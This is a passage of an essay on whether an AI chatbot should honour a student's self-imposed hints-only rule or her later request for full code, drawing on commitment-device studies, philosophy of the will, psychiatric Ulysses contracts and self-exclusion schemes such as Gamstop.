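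If the same is true of AI, results from trials such as the one in Turkey will overstate what an optional hints-only setting would do for a class. Research on deadlines suggests the overstatement would be smaller. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) let one section of a course for executives choose binding deadlines for three papers, and set evenly spaced deadlines for another section. Most of those with a choice set deadlines before the end of the course, even though choosing the last day for everything would have left them more freedom. But the section with imposed deadlines got better grades. In a second experiment, people proofread texts for pay. Those who set their own deadlines found more errors than people with a single final deadline, but they did not choose the most useful deadlines, since people with imposed, evenly spaced ones found even more errors.

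Later experiments disagree even on that. One found that students again wanted deadlines for themselves, but that deadlines did not make them more likely to finish. Another let students choose to make attendance count towards their grade. Nearly all of them did, and they then came to class more often than students whose attendance was compulsory from the start. With so many accepting, the result can't be explained by only the keenest students signing up. Perhaps people resent a rule less when they have chosen it.

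How often people had to choose may explain part of the disagreement. The students who made their attendance count decided once, and the rule then applied for the rest of the course, while people with the optional site blocker could leave it off. A hints-only instruction is more like the site blocker because the student can delete it on Thursday, even if on Sunday she thinks of it as a rule for the week.

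Two large trials in online courses also had different results. Patterson (2018), in *Can behavioral tools improve online student outcomes?*, tested three pieces of software with 657 students. One was a commitment device that let students limit in advance how long they could spend on distracting websites. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (Meenakshi V, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this device raised study time by 24% and course completion by 40%, and contrasts it with a trial by Baker, Evans and Dee (2016), who randomly invited some of 18,043 learners to schedule in advance when they would watch lectures. Learners could ignore their schedules, and the invitation did not make them persist any longer.

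Commitments sometimes work without enforcement. Meenakshi V and colleagues also mention a trial in which just writing down a study plan raised completion by about 29%. The two trials differed in too many other ways to show that enforcement caused the difference in their results.

Fairly good evidence supports limits on screen time. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott et al., 2021) reports a randomized experiment in which people used their phones substantially less when they could set limits on their future use. The researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. They also paid some people to cut back temporarily, and use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that it was partly a habit. If asking for answers is also a habit, a few weeks of hints could help the student even after her commitment ends. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI.

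The Texas students whom Aksoy and colleagues encouraged to install the phone app felt less distracted in class, by 0.13 standard deviations. Their grades were 0.05 to 0.07 points higher on a four-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers left out courses that students had failed or not completed, the difference was 0.07 to 0.08 points and less likely to be due to chance. But leaving out those courses could bias the comparison, because the app may have affected who failed. These averages include everyone encouraged to install the app, and the encouragement raised the share who used it at all by only about 25 percentage points, so the effect on users may be larger.

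### A course that opened only by appointment

Meenakshi V and colleagues tested a much stricter scheme than a screen-time limit, in a web development course in an Indian internship programme with 946 enrolled learners. Five weeks after the course opened, the researchers began letting learners enter the platform only during a two-hour window they had booked, though once inside they could keep studying after the window ended. Learners could book up to two days ahead, and anyone who used a full window earned an extra booking for the same day.

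Over the next 25 days, 317 learners made 1,862 bookings that the researchers could evaluate. Meenakshi V and colleagues report that learners honoured 86.8% of them, but they counted a booking as honoured if the learner was active for more than one minute of the two-hour window. Learners were active for at least half of the window in only 54.9% of bookings. The course software recorded only time in the video player, so learners may have studied somewhat more than these figures show.

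The learners also didn't plan far ahead. They made 87.5% of their bookings on the day they meant to study.

| When the learner booked | Bookings | Honoured |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | 1,630 | 88.8% |
| One day ahead | 216 | 73.6% |
| Two days ahead | 16 | 62.5% |

Present bias could explain this pattern, but so could unexpected events, which are more likely over two days than over an afternoon. The promise the student makes on Sunday about Thursday has to last twice as long as the longest gap in the table. She might keep it more reliably if the chatbot asked her to renew it at the start of each evening, before she got stuck. However, people who book on the same day may already be about to study, so deciding later would not necessarily make her as reliable as they were.

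The main result is that 180 learners who had been studying before the change and then started booking went from an average of 1.01 active days a week to 1.33, about one extra day every three weeks. The median learner gained only 0.17 days a week, so large gains by some people raised the average.

These 180 learners were not a random sample. Nobody could study without a booking, so learners who disliked the scheme could not stay in the course as a comparison. Anyone who quit because of it would be among the 603 people who were active only before the change, and the researchers left that group out of their estimates. Many of the 603 had finished the course. But the learners who carried on were willing to book, and they may have been about to study more anyway.

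Meenakshi V and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing the same people's activity in an earlier course that didn't require bookings. Learners who booked were active 1.37 more days a week than in the earlier course. Much of this gain probably came from the earlier course winding down, because learners had completed 97.7% of it by the time the scheme began. Across all 810 learners who had taken both courses, the gain was only 0.04 days.

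The near-zero figure is weak evidence that booking fails, because most of the 810 had finished the second course before booking began and could not have benefited. But it means the improvement appears only among people who chose to continue under the new rule. The researchers therefore claim an effect only for learners who adopted the scheme, and they did not measure whether those people learned more.

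### When another chatbot is one tab away

The course in India was available only on the platform that required a booking, so a learner could not get the videos or the certificate without booking first. A student who sets one chatbot to withhold code, however, can still get it from another.

Some people use AI from other sources when researchers withhold it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which only some participants received an AI assistant. The researchers estimate that 13% of those without it used AI anyway. They had direct evidence for 6% and inferred the other 7% from sudden jumps in the length of people's answers. These participants had not chosen to go without AI. Someone who has chosen the restriction may be less inclined to get around it, but a deadline and an assignment that matters to her may tempt her to.

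The experiment with YouTube videos is more encouraging. 40% of participants offered money to have the videos removed from the task page, even though they could still watch anything they liked in another tab. Only 18% of those who faced the videos opened any tab unrelated to the task or to YouTube. Putting a mild temptation out of sight may therefore be enough. A hints-only chatbot could help the student in the same way if she turns to it automatically and wouldn't think of opening another.

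But a video only distracts people from their work, while a finished program does it for them. If the student wants the solution because her assignment is due in the morning, putting it out of sight won't make it less useful to her. The evidence from phones and videos therefore applies best to casual requests she makes out of habit, and least to those she makes when the deadline is close and her program still doesn't work.

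People can also make up for a restriction by doing less of something else. In Texas, the students encouraged to use the phone app spent significantly less time studying on campus. Perhaps they needed less study because they had paid attention in class, but they may also have felt they had done enough. A student who spends three hours writing a program with only hints from the AI might likewise skip the reading, or ask the AI to write her history essay because she is tired. To find out whether her commitment was worthwhile, she would have to look at all her work, not just her programming.

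Limits on AI help are also harder to enforce than limits on time. An app can check whether a phone is locked, and the Indian platform recorded what learners watched about every 15 seconds. A chatbot has to judge whether each hint gives too much away, and it has no record of what the student asked elsewhere. The classmate who reads the student's chats might catch some of what the chatbot misses by asking her to explain how her program runs.

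The missing experiment would not be hard to run. An instructor could offer a random half of a large programming course a hints-only setting that locks for a week at a time, and give the other half the same chatbot without the lock. All students would take the same exam without AI and report in an anonymous survey how often they had used other chatbots. The instructor should compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, as OpenAI did in its trial of study mode. If about a quarter of the students accepted the offer, as in the online game, detecting a modest effect would require a very large course.

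## Should an assistant obey the earlier request or the later one?

Even if the student's rule helps her learn and the chatbot can hold her to it, we still need to ask whether it should. A better exam result wouldn't by itself entitle anyone to ignore what a competent adult is asking for. The chatbot has to choose between her two requests, much as Pelc's shipmates had to decide which Ulysses to trust. Philosophers have proposed several ways to make that choice.

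### Desires and values

One argument for the earlier request starts from second-order desires. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, points out that someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients, but not want to take it. Frankfurt is more interested in what he calls a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. His example is a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to determine what he does. If another desire moves him when the time comes, he isn't acting on the desire he wants to act on, even though he still wants to concentrate.

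The student is in much the same position. On Sunday she wants her desire to learn to prevail on Thursday, but she suspects her desire for the solution will be stronger by then. Frankfurt thinks someone who forms a volition like this identifies with one of her desires and withdraws from the other, so his unwilling addict can say that the force that makes him take the drug is not his own. On this view, a chatbot that writes the code serves a desire the student has disowned.

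Frankfurt was writing about free will, though, and his account describes a person at one time. If the student still wishes on Thursday that she didn't want the solution, her second-order volition supports a refusal. But she may be content to want it. She would then resemble Frankfurt's willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would restore it if it faded, and who he holds takes the drug of his own free will. Nothing in Frankfurt's theory favours the volition she had four days earlier. He also concedes that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, so a rule she wrote on impulse after watching a video about study habits would count as one too.

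Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why a desire should gain any authority from being about another desire. The student wants the code, she wants to learn, and she wants the second desire to win. Watson argues that the third desire joins the conflict without settling it. She could care as little about whether it wins as about whether the other two do. A fourth desire, about the third, would only raise the same question. Frankfurt had anticipated this problem and replied that a decisive commitment to one desire ends the series, because it leaves no further question to ask. Watson finds this reply arbitrary, because refusing to go any higher doesn't explain why the desire at that level should count as what the person really wants.

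Watson appeals to values instead. To value something is to think it good or worth doing, and people can desire things they don't value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without thinking there is anything good about doing so. Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends she would say make up a good and defensible life, if asked in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment". He also thinks people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, and only then form views about which of their desires should lead them to act. This seems true of the student, who was probably thinking about programming on Sunday, not about her desires.

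Watson gives a better reason for respecting the Sunday request, which is that it may express what the student thinks is worth doing. The Thursday request can be misleading because, as he also explains, some desires colour a person's judgment while they last. She sincerely calls something worthwhile that she did not think worthwhile before and will not afterwards. At midnight the student may be convinced that nobody needs to write loops by hand any more, and by Friday lunchtime she may have dropped the idea.

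The student's calm when she wrote the rule on Sunday is some evidence that it reflects her values, but it isn't proof. Watson notes that upbringing can leave people with aversions they don't endorse, such as a horror of divorce in someone who sees no reason to stay married. If the student's teachers have always called AI a form of cheating, she may ask for hints out of guilt. Her request would then sound like a judgment about what is worth doing, even though she might not value programming at all.

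### Schelling's two selves

Schelling is less confident that there is a true self. He describes people as behaving as if two selves took turns in command, each with its own aims and strong views about what happens during the other's turn. In ordinary changes of mood, something like a referee plans fairly for all the person's moods, but Schelling can find no referee between the two selves.

Schelling's discussion of Ahab shows how easy it is to take sides without noticing. He first thought the sailors were obviously right to hold Ahab down for the hot iron, since in Ahab's place he would have thanked them afterwards. Then he began to wonder what his thanks would prove, since it was easy to be brave when he was not about to be burned. He imagines recovering, thanking the crew, and hearing that his other leg is infected and needs the same treatment. He might want to take back his thanks, in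 case they thought he was asking for it again. Schelling ends up doubting that he can judge whether a life is worth an hour of extreme pain, though he finds himself siding with the Ahab who wants to live.

He makes a similar admission about people who won't get out of bed. He writes about them only when he is awake, so nobody argues for the self that would rather sleep. Anyone who considers the student's case at leisure has the same bias. They are in the position she was in on Sunday, and a fourth hour of debugging seems quite bearable to them because they don't have to do it.

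Schelling mentions a possible tiebreaker from Jon Elster. Usually one self plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, which cares only about the present. Elster suggests that this difference could be a basis for choosing the authentic self. On Sunday the student was thinking about Thursday, and by then she is hardly thinking about Sunday, so the distinction fits her well.

However, the self that wants the code can also plan ahead. Schelling worries about what happens if the wrong self acts first. Suppose the student gets her solution on Thursday and, relieved, types a new rule: "Write all my assignments in full for the rest of term, and if I ask for hints only, ignore me." By the following Sunday, this is the earlier request, and it is just as strategic as her old one. If the earlier request always won, the chatbot would have to keep writing her assignments even as she begged it to stop.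 Hardly anyone would accept that. So any authority her original rule has can't come just from being first or from her planning ahead.

Schelling describes a patient who pleads to die at night and is relieved at midday that nobody listened, and writes that "both selves can be authentic." If he is right, the problem is how to treat both selves fairly, rather than which one is real. This is a terrible dilemma for the patient but much less so for the student, because her two selves can compromise. The chatbot might explain why her program crashes and leave her to write the correction. Schelling thinks such bargains are hard to reach when the two selves are never present at the same time, but a chatbot that has both of her messages could at least propose one.

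### The Russian nobleman

The Sunday and Thursday students disagree about one evening, but Derek Parfit considered a person whose whole outlook changes. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes the case from Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons*. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years, and he intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of the man who asks as a "corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask, and she refuses.

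Parfit thinks the wife is right. On his view, being the same person over time depends on psychological connections, such as memories and character, which can be stronger or weaker. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) had already argued that when these connections are weak enough, we may regard the later self as distinct from the earlier one, and that the person's past commitments then bind less. Only the person who received a promise can release someone from it. The wife made hers to the young socialist, who in the relevant sense no longer exists, so nobody can release her.

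Parfit's argument doesn't support holding the student to her rule, because it applies only to someone who has changed a great deal. Between Sunday and Thursday she keeps practically all her memories, traits and plans, so she is the same self who made the request and can withdraw it. Suppose instead that at eighteen she told her chatbot never to write code for her, and at thirty she runs a bakery and needs a program to print labels. On Parfit's reasoning, the chatbot might owe it to the eighteen-year-old to refuse.

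Beck rebuts this by pointing out that Parfit also holds that nobody can bind another person by a promise. If the middle-aged Russian is a different self, the young man had no right to give away his inheritance, and if he is the same self, he can release his wife. The same dilemma applies to the baker. Beck adds that the wife must also have changed over twenty years, so by the same reasoning she may no longer be the person who promised. She may not even be married, since the husband she made her vows to has, in the relevant sense, died.

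Beck accepts that connections come in degrees, and that the older Russian keeps many of his memories and projects even without his socialism. The husband therefore keeps some right to release his wife from her promise, and she keeps some duty to refuse him. Beck says nobody knows how to weigh that right against that duty. Perhaps the wife's refusal seems admirable mainly because the peasants get the land. Nobody but the student benefits if a chatbot refuses to write her loops, so that reason for admiring a refusal doesn't apply to her case.

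### Binding a competent patient

Psychiatric ethics has dealt with the conflict between earlier and later wishes in much more detail, and with far higher stakes. One example is Lucy, a microbiology professor with schizophrenia. Medication keeps her well and has few side effects. Every so often she decides she has been well for so long that she doesn't need it, and stops taking it. She then becomes distrustful, hears voices, disappears and lives on the streets until the police take her to hospital. A Ulysses contract would let her doctors treat her early in the next episode, even if she objected.

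Relying on Lucy's earlier wishes is not very controversial if she is no longer competent when she objects. The dispute is about patients who are legally competent both when they sign and when they refuse. Critics say that enforcing the contract against these patients is strong paternalism, which overrides a person's choice even though she is competent and knows what she is choosing. Weak or soft paternalism interferes only when there is some doubt that the choice is voluntary and informed.

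Spellecy (2003), in *Reviving Ulysses Contracts*, argues that enforcing some of these contracts is only weak paternalism, because they embody plans for the future. Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, explain that he draws on Michael Bratman's theory that plans have a kind of inertia that desires lack. Someone who has made a plan doesn't reopen the question every time she feels like doing something else. On this account, Lucy has genuinely changed her mind only if she has rationally reconsidered her plan, and a strong desire to refuse isn't enough. The doctors would look at how she reached her decision, without judging whether it was a good one.

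This also seems a sensible way to think about the student. She can want the code badly without having reconsidered her plan for the week. But a competent adult doesn't normally need to show that she has reasoned well before people do as she asks, and the student might fairly object that nobody checked her reasoning on Sunday either.

Davis (2008) argues in *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract When Ulysses is Competent to Refuse* that doctors respect a patient's autonomy by letting her shape her circumstances as she wishes over time, rather than by consulting her past wishes or just giving her whatever she wants right now, because she will live with the results. This helps explain why the assistant shouldn't follow the student's Thursday request just because it is the latest, since she also has to sit the exam. But she has to live with a failed assignment too, so looking ahead doesn't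 show which of her requests would give her the life she wants.

Standing and Lawlor argue that competence comes in degrees. A guitarist becomes more competent with practice, and legal competence is a threshold on a similar scale. A patient who is "spiralling", their word for the period when symptoms return before a full relapse, may still be legally competent but much less competent than when she signed her contract. Standing and Lawlor suggest either comparing her competence at the two times or raising the threshold for a patient who has a carefully considered contract.

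The student may be a little less competent at midnight on Thursday than she was on Sunday afternoon, because she is tired and may be overestimating how much work is left. But she also knows more now that she has seen the assignment and tried to do it. If ordinary tiredness were enough to discount a request, an assistant could discount much of what people ask for late at night. Standing and Lawlor avoid this problem by limiting their proposal to people who, unlike the student, have a severe episodic illness, have relapsed before, and wrote their contract for that reason.

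Another of their arguments, which applies better to an assistant, uses the well-known example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can call out to warn him, a soft paternalist may hold him back until it is clear he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him go. Likewise, doctors could treat a spiralling patient, and once she is stable, she could change or cancel her contract. Standing and Lawlor imagine a crew of soft paternalists who tell Ulysses he is welcome to return to the Sirens later, once he can no longer hear them.

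Standing and Lawlor imagine a modern version of the story in which Ulysses sails on autopilot, tied to a mast that only a controller on shore can release. By radio, Ulysses makes a good case for letting him go. He understands that everyone who has tried to reach the Sirens has died, but he argues that this only shows the attempt is very risky, and says he can't think of a better way to die. He could well pass a standard test of competence. Standing and Lawlor think it would be extreme to say that the controller must let him go, and they conclude that the question is when to respect such contracts, not whether to.

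Their answer depends partly on the restriction being temporary and on how bad a relapse would be. A chatbot's refusal is temporary in that the student can change her rule on Friday. But if the assignment is due on Friday morning, she can't recover the time she lost on Thursday night. And if the chatbot helps her despite the rule, she loses one evening's practice, which is much less serious than becoming homeless.

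### What does she value now?

*Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts* (van Willigenburg and Delaere, 2005) argues that the real issue in psychiatric contracts is authenticity, although writers often defend them as strengthening a patient's control over herself. If that is correct, what matters is whether the refusal fits what the patient really cares about. Franklin-Hall turns this into a test, arguing that a person has authority to enter a Ulysses contract only insofar as her earlier will is a better expression than her later will of the values that are still hers at the later time.

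The test measures both requests against the values she has on Thursday. Neither request counts for more because it came first or last. The test rejects the rule she typed in relief after getting her solution, since by the following Sunday that rule doesn't express what she cares about. It also reverses Parfit's verdict on the nobleman. If the older man has really lost his socialist ideals, the contract loses its authority because the young man's wishes express values the older man no longer holds. Parfit thought this same loss of ideals was the reason nobody could cancel the contract.

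Three versions of the student show how the test works. Each wrote the same rule on Sunday and asks for the complete program on Thursday night.

The first student is tired and tempted. She still wants to be able to program, and if asked over breakfast, she would say the exercise was worth doing. As in the present bias example, only the weight of the effort has changed since Sunday. Her Sunday request passes the test, although one could object that the effort is real and that she also values not being miserable at midnight. The best answer is that on Sunday she expected Thursday to be unpleasant, expected to ask for the solution because of it, and decided that this wasn't a good enough reason. That answer is weaker if the evening turned out much worse than she expected.

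The second student is no longer interested in programming. She visited a biology laboratory on Tuesday, decided by Wednesday to change her degree, and now only wants to pass the course. Her Sunday request expressed a value she no longer has, so it fails the test. As far as her own rule is concerned, the chatbot should write the code, though her instructor may have a rule as well. The same goes for a student who asked for hints on Sunday only because she felt guilty. Her rule never had any authority, although the chatbot could hardly have known that.

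The third student's class has built a scheduling program for a food bank. It has to work at seven on Friday morning or the deliveries won't go out, and her part still crashes. She values programming as much as ever, but she cares more about people getting their food. She did on Sunday too, but she didn't think of an emergency like this when she wrote the rule. The later request better reflects her values, so the chatbot should help her. Schelling considers both kinds of problem in his discussion of legally binding vows. A man who has sworn off tobacco may learn that he is terminally ill, so he might as well smoke, and a woman who asked the authorities to revoke her driving licence may urgently need to drive.

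The assistant should give both the second and third students the code, but treat their rules differently afterwards. The second student's rule should end, because it no longer serves anything she cares about. The third student's rule should resume on Friday afternoon. If the assistant treated every exception as a cancellation, it would take away a commitment she still wants.

An ordinary deadline doesn't make the first student's case like the third's. If she knew on Sunday that the assignment was due on Friday morning, she made her plan with that deadline in mind. Her case would be different if she had just learned that failing this one assignment meant failing the year.

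Franklin-Hall says a person has authority "only insofar as" the condition holds, so a request that fails his test shouldn't bind her. But the chatbot doesn't necessarily have to enforce every request that passes. The first student might pass by a small margin, and there could still be reasons to give her what she now asks for, such as the value of letting adults make their own mistakes.

### Refusing without restraining

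The crew tied Ulysses up, and psychiatrists may have to hold a patient down to treat her. A chatbot that refuses to write code does nothing to the student's body and doesn't confine her, so its refusal seems much easier to justify.

Standing and Lawlor, like many people, think that doing harm is generally worse than allowing it. This is a problem for psychiatric contracts, because a doctor who enforces one by treating a patient against her will does something that would usually be an assault, while a doctor who respects her refusal only allows a relapse. The chatbot keeps its contract by doing nothing and would have to write the program to break it, so in its case the distinction favours keeping the contract.

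Standing and Lawlor also argue that an omission can be as bad as an action, giving the example of a father who lets his baby starve because he thinks this is better than smothering her. His omission is so bad because the baby depends on him and he has a duty to care for her. The student doesn't depend on the chatbot in that way as long as she can open another one. But if her food bank has approved only one assistant and it is eleven at night, she may depend on it heavily, and a refusal begins to look more like neglect.

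The assistant can also be compared to a friend who won't give a cigarette to someone trying to quit. Schelling observes that we may feel guilty if we hand one over, and that when someone has asked for our help in advance, we usually feel we owe it to the self who asked, because that is the one we'll have to face tomorrow. Nobody would say the friend is restraining the smoker. But the comparison fits a paid assistant less well. Because the student has a subscription, the chatbot is more like a friend who is keeping her own cigarettes for her, and that friend needs a better reason to refuse.

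One could also say that the student's freedom to go elsewhere makes the refusal pointless rather than justified. Whether this is right depends on which students leave. In an invented example, students demand code despite their own rules on 100 Thursdays. On 70 of them, the student is only tempted and would lose 1 unit of practice by getting the code. On the other 30, she has a good reason and would lose 3 units by going without it. If no other help existed, refusing every time would prevent a loss of 70 units but cause a loss of 90, so the chatbot ought to give in.

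Now suppose other chatbots are available, and that half of the tempted students and nine in ten of those with a good reason switch to one. Refusing then stops only 35 tempted students, which saves 35 units. But only 3 of the 30 students with a good reason go without help, which loses 9 units. If switching loses another 0.1 units for each of the 62 students who leave, that adds 6.2. In total, refusing saves 35 units and loses about 15, so it is much easier to justify than before, even though it stops half as many tempted students.

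This result would not hold if the tempted students left as readily as the others. If nine in ten of them also went elsewhere, refusing would gain 7 units and lose 18. The experiment with the YouTube videos supports the first set of figures when the temptation is mild. When an assignment is due in the morning, the second set may be more accurate.

Adding up gains and losses also leaves out the objection to Russell's machine, that overruling an adult for her own good is paternalistic even when she can easily get around the refusal. A refusal she asked for in advance is far less insulting than one she never asked for, but it is still insulting if she really has changed her mind.

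### Telling the three students apart

All three students type roughly the same thing, so the chatbot can't tell them apart by the request alone. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) discusses personalized AI advisers, which try to help people decide by their own standards, and calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. Such an adviser can "drop anchor" and stick to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and adjust to whatever the user values or aspires to now. An adviser that drops anchor gets the second version of the student wrong, and one that chases the horizon risks getting the first version wrong.

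Part of the problem is that people are often unclear about who they want to be. The paper warns that a person's picture of this can be romanticized or contradictory, and that it rarely stays the same over time. Suppose the student has written a new rule every Sunday for two months and broken it every Thursday. She may value programming and need a firmer commitment, or she may like to think of herself as a programmer but not much want to program. Watson would find the second explanation more likely as the weeks go by, because he holds that we have reason to doubt someone values a thing if she is never inclined to act on that value. There is much less reason for doubt if she writes some of the loops herself each week before giving up.

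*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* recommends "co-reasoning", in which the adviser involves the user in working out what to do and confronts her with any mismatch between what she says she values, what she aspires to value and how she behaves. On Thursday, the chatbot could quote her Sunday message and ask what has changed. The first student might say that nothing has and she just wants to go to bed. The second would mention biology, and the third the food bank. It would help if the rule included her reasons, as Standing and Lawlor require of psychiatric contracts, because the chatbot could then ask whether they still hold.

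The assistant could also ask whether she wants to cancel the rule for the rest of term. The second student should readily say yes, since the rule is no use to her. The other two would probably want to keep it and make an exception for tonight. The question discourages dishonest answers, because a tempted student who cancels the rule to get one program also loses it for next week, unless she writes it again.

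The assistant can also consider when the student first said she had changed her mind. Standing and Lawlor compare two patients, both called Jack. One makes an appointment to cancel his contract because he has changed his mind. The other says he has changed his mind when the police have already picked him up and a doctor is trying to treat him. The first Jack is much more convincing. If the student had told the chatbot on Wednesday morning that she was giving up programming, it would have little reason to doubt her. If she first mentions it at midnight, two minutes after her program crashes, Watson's warning about desires that colour a person's judgment applies. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because a student who lost interest on Wednesday may not have thought about her chatbot's settings until they got in the way.

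Questioning the student has drawbacks. In an emergency she doesn't have time to discuss her values, and if she is merely tired she can learn what to say. The chatbot can't check that the food bank exists. A fluent chatbot that asks her at midnight whether this is really who she wants to be could also talk her out of a genuine change of mind. The paper suggests that co-reasoning may protect users from having their values hijacked, but that depends on the adviser taking her answers seriously.

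The chatbot will therefore often have to act without knowing which student it is dealing with. Schelling's suggestion for such cases is to weigh how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do. If p is the chance that the earlier request still expresses her values better, L is what she loses if the chatbot wrongly gives in, and R is what she loses if it wrongly refuses, then refusing is the better bet when

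p × L > (1 − p) × R

or, rearranged, when p is greater than R ÷ (L + R). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the chatbot should refuse whenever it is more likely than not that she is only tempted. In the example with 100 Thursdays, R was three times L, so without other chatbots p would have had to be above 75%, and it was 70%. If a wrong refusal would do twenty times as much harm as a wrong solution, p has to be above 95%, which a chatbot could hardly ever justify from a few lines of text.

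The chatbot should usually believe a student who describes a specific emergency, even though some students will make one up. Losing an evening's practice to a lie is less serious than forcing an honest student to tell the food bank that its program doesn't work. The chatbot can wait before helping when a student suddenly says she has never cared about programming, because if that is true, it will still be true in an hour.

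## How should a commitment to go without help be revoked?

An hour's wait before the AI helps again does little harm to a student who has really given up programming. But a student who is only tempted can also wait an hour and then get her code, so the rule doesn't protect her. If nobody could revoke the commitment, though, a student whose food bank needs its program by morning couldn't get help.

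Schelling asks whether anyone can design a way out of a commitment "skillfully designed to make it impossible to back out". It has to release people who have changed their minds, like his terminally ill smoker, and people in emergencies, like his driver who gave up her licence, but not people who merely want to give in, or the commitment would be pointless. All of them ask to be released, so the procedure has to tell them apart by something other than the request, such as how long they are willing to wait or whether someone who knows them agrees.

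### Promises to others and vows to oneself

Courts often deal with people who regret a commitment, but the commitment is nearly always a promise to someone else. A friend who invests in the student's business can sue her if she breaks a promise to repay him, but nobody can sue her for breaking a promise to herself to do twenty push-ups before breakfast. Schelling's explanation is that whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it, so someone who makes a promise to herself can let herself off whenever she likes. He calls such a promise a vow, a term he took from Charles Fried, and writes that it "has no standing at law".

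Bringing in a second party doesn't help much if its only role is to hold the person to her vow. Schelling gives the example of a weight-loss farm. In the United States in 1982, a guest could agree to pay the managers only if they kept her there, but they had to let her go if she asked, and she couldn't sue them afterwards for giving in. The army can hold a recruit who joined to learn discipline because it has its own interest in the contract. A chatbot is more like the farm. The company that runs it loses nothing if the chatbot writes the student's loops, and may lose a customer if it refuses.

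Courts are much stricter about promises to other people. American courts usually look at what the parties agreed to when they made the contract and disregard later changes of mind (Matsumura, 2014, *Binding Future Selves*). An event such as the death of a key person can excuse someone from a promise, but not if it was foreseeable.

Matsumura also describes an exception, a Massachusetts case from 2000 in which a divorced woman wanted to use four frozen embryos. Her former husband had signed forms that gave them to her if the couple separated. The court refused to let her use them, and added that it would not have made him a parent against his will even if the agreement had been clear. Matsumura objects that courts reasoning this way don't explain why the later wish should count for more than the earlier one.

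The foreseeability test seems useful for the student's deadline. She knew on Sunday that the assignment was due on Friday morning, so the deadline would not release her. But a strict judge could say that the student with the food bank should have foreseen her crash too, because programs crash all the time. Courts have a reason to be strict, because someone else is relying on the promise. Nobody is relying on the student to write her own loops, so a chatbot can be more lenient.

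Schelling imagines a new kind of contract, in which a person could not release the other party from their obligation. Someone who signs up for parachute lessons could agree that the instructor must push her out of the plane if she can't make herself jump. A smoker could have himself locked in a cell for thirty days. If he screamed to get out, someone would have to check why. If he only wanted a cigarette, the authorities would certify that the contract was working, and his jailers could ignore any further screams.

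The inspection would be the most useful part of this proposal for a chatbot to borrow. The smoker can't end the contract by asking, but he can always have someone check whether something is wrong. An inspector can see whether the cell is on fire, but a chatbot has little to inspect except what the student types.

Schelling was not sure that such contracts would be a good thing. He thought they would be least dangerous if they did not depend on the government to enforce them. A chatbot's refusal meets that condition, and its worst consequences are usually much milder than a month in a cell.

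### Ways out that people already use

Dutch law allows psychiatric self-binding directives, in which patients agree in advance to compulsory treatment that they expect to refuse. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a comparison of three European countries, describes the law's main requirements. The patient must be at least 16, and an independent physician must assess her mental capacity. The directive must state the maximum duration of the treatment and the conditions for ending it, so while she is well, the patient largely decides when the treatment will end.

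According to a factsheet from the Dutch care provider Fivoor (2020), the patient and her clinician write the directive together, and the medical director also signs it. To change or withdraw it, she has to go through the same procedure, including the capacity check. She can therefore cancel it while she is well, but during an episode she will probably fail the check. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, treats it as a defining feature of such directives that patients cannot revoke them in the circumstances they wrote them for.

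The directive alone does not authorize treatment. If the patient resists, an independent psychiatrist writes a medical statement, the public prosecutor applies to a court, and a judge decides within three working days. Before authorizing compulsory care, the judge must establish that the patient has a mental disorder, that it creates a risk of harm, and that the treatment is proportionate (*Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*). In *ECLI:NL:RBGEL:2022:3442* (2022), the district court Rechtbank Gelderland explains that judges must generally respect a competent patient's refusal if her disorder puts only her at risk.

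The student has no disorder and endangers nobody, so by these standards she would be released from her commitment as soon as she asked. The Dutch rules are useful to her mainly as an example of how to check a request for release.

They also show how slow a careful check can be. The three working days cover only the judge's decision, and the whole authorization can take more than four weeks. A Dutch interview study, also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that very few patients have completed a directive since the rules began in 2008, and that doctors rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. A British study, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, reports that the main concern is how to be sure that a patient's capacity is impaired when doctors enforce her directive. A chatbot judging how tired a student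 is would have far less evidence than a psychiatrist assessing capacity.

Gamblers in Great Britain can use a much blunter scheme, Gamstop, which bars them from every online gambling company licensed there. They can sign up in a few minutes, and the ban takes effect within 24 hours (Gamstop, *Before you start*). They choose a minimum term of six months, one year or five years and cannot end the ban during that time (Gamstop, *History*).

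When the term of a gambler's self-exclusion through Gamstop ends, the ban continues for another seven years unless he gets a code from his account and phones Gamstop between 10am and 8pm (*My exclusion has expired. How do I remove it?*). Nobody contacts him to say that he can do this (*How will I know when my exclusion period has expired?*). After the call, he must wait out a 24-hour cooling-off period (*I have removed my exclusion. Why can't I gamble?*).

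The phone line's opening hours probably help. Schelling points out that officials issue marriage licences only in the daytime and that legislatures read a bill twice. He thinks such delays guard against an impetuous self that is in control long enough to act but not to outlast the wait. A gambler who decides at midnight that he wants to bet again must still want to at ten the next morning, and again a day later.

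Gamstop's published rules don't show how many gamblers stay away from betting, but they seem to suit the problem, because a night of gambling can cost someone his savings and hardly anybody urgently needs to gamble. A student, though, may well have an urgent need for code.

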